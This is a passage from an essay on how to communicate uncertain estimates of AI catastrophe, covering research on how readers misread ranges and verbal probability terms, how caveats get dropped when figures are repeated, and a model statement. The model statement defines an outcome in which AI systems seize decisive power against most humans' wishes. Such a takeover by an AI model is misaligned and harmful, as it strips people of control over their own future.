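Part of the reason may be that people hardly notice ranges. In the British COVID study, readers found the forecast no more uncertain with the range than without it, although the top of the range was almost three times the bottom. In one of the 2020 experiments, halving or doubling the uncertainty did not significantly change how uncertain a number seemed. So readers might react to "20% unassigned" much as they would to "40% unassigned" unless the speaker explains why the difference matters.

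Readers may also decide for themselves where in a range the truth lies. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's existing views on climate change and gun laws influenced how they interpreted ranges on those subjects. If the same happens with AI, readers who are already worried will take "25% to 55%" to mean nearly 55%, and those who aren't, nearly 25%.

None of these experiments included a share that the speaker had explicitly left unassigned, and no known experiment does. Researchers could easily run one by showing people the illustrative estimate and asking how likely it is that none of the three named outcomes will happen. Anyone who answered "30%" would have mistaken the unassigned share for the probability of a catch-all outcome.

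### Why words are worse than numbers

Replacing 15% and 45% with words, to avoid looking too precise, risks misleading readers. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested the climate panel's probability terms on members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. The panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but according to Fordham University, the great majority took it to mean around 70%. Putting the numbers next to the words doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

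The numbers have to be in the sentence itself. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that giving people a table of definitions helped only slightly, and that people tend to read high probabilities as lower than intended and low ones as higher. Budescu (2016) advised the panel to combine words with numbers and to let authors narrow the standard range when their evidence allows it, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

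Professionals disagree about these words as well. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8%, possibly because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high to someone whose job is to prevent deaths. People who study human extinction could easily use the word the same way.

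### How the split gets lost

Even a carefully worded estimate tends to lose its qualifications when people repeat it. Bates's essay is an extreme case because it argues against summary figures but opens with one. Anyone who repeats only the 1.6% leaves out the 5% of simulations in which catastrophe was at least as likely as not.

A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thinks readers often remember the lowest number they see. The commenter's main example is a 2016 article by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of AI transforming the world within 20 years, "with moderate robustness", and at least 1% "with high robustness". Both figures are lower limits, so readers never learned how high he thought the chance might be. The commenter also says journalists took an early draft of a 2019 post by Christiano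 to mean that a sudden or violent takeover was fairly unlikely.

These are one person's impressions, not a study of readers, but Carlsmith's own report shows how the problem arises. His estimate at the time was about 5% by 2070, and he gave a range of 0.1% to 40% in footnote 178. Few people who repeat the 5% have probably read that footnote.

Readers could miss the unassigned 30% in the illustrative estimate even if newspapers quote the speaker correctly. If one newspaper reports only that the speaker puts AI catastrophe at 25%, its readers may add the 30% to fine and conclude that the speaker is 75% confident that things will be fine. If another reports only that the speaker is 45% confident that things will be fine, its readers may add the 30% to catastrophe and conclude that the speaker expects one.

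### A model statement

Many people will repeat only the first sentence of an estimate, so that sentence should contain the date and both ends of the range. The definitions can come next, followed by the shares and the reason for leaving some of the total unassigned. In this version of the illustrative estimate, the unassigned 30% stands for missing evidence. A speaker who meant something else by it would need to change the final paragraph.

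> I put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2100 between 25% and 55%, and I have no best guess within that range. By "catastrophe" I mean either takeover, in which AI systems hold decisive power against the wishes of most humans and no group of humans can take it back, or misuse, in which people using AI as a tool have killed at least a tenth of humanity or set up a tyranny that nobody can remove, without a takeover. If neither has happened by then, I call the outcome "fine", even if something else has gone badly wrong. Allowing for the efforts I expect people to make to prevent a catastrophe, my evidence supports at least 15% for takeover, 10% for misuse and 45% for fine. I leave the other 30% unassigned among these three outcomes. All of it could belong to any one of them, so takeover could be as high as 45%, misuse as high as 40% or fine as high as 75%, but not all at once. I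 don't divide it because nobody has seen how AI systems behave when they are capable of taking over, and I have no view about what we would find. If we had a reliable way to test such systems, I could assign more of it.
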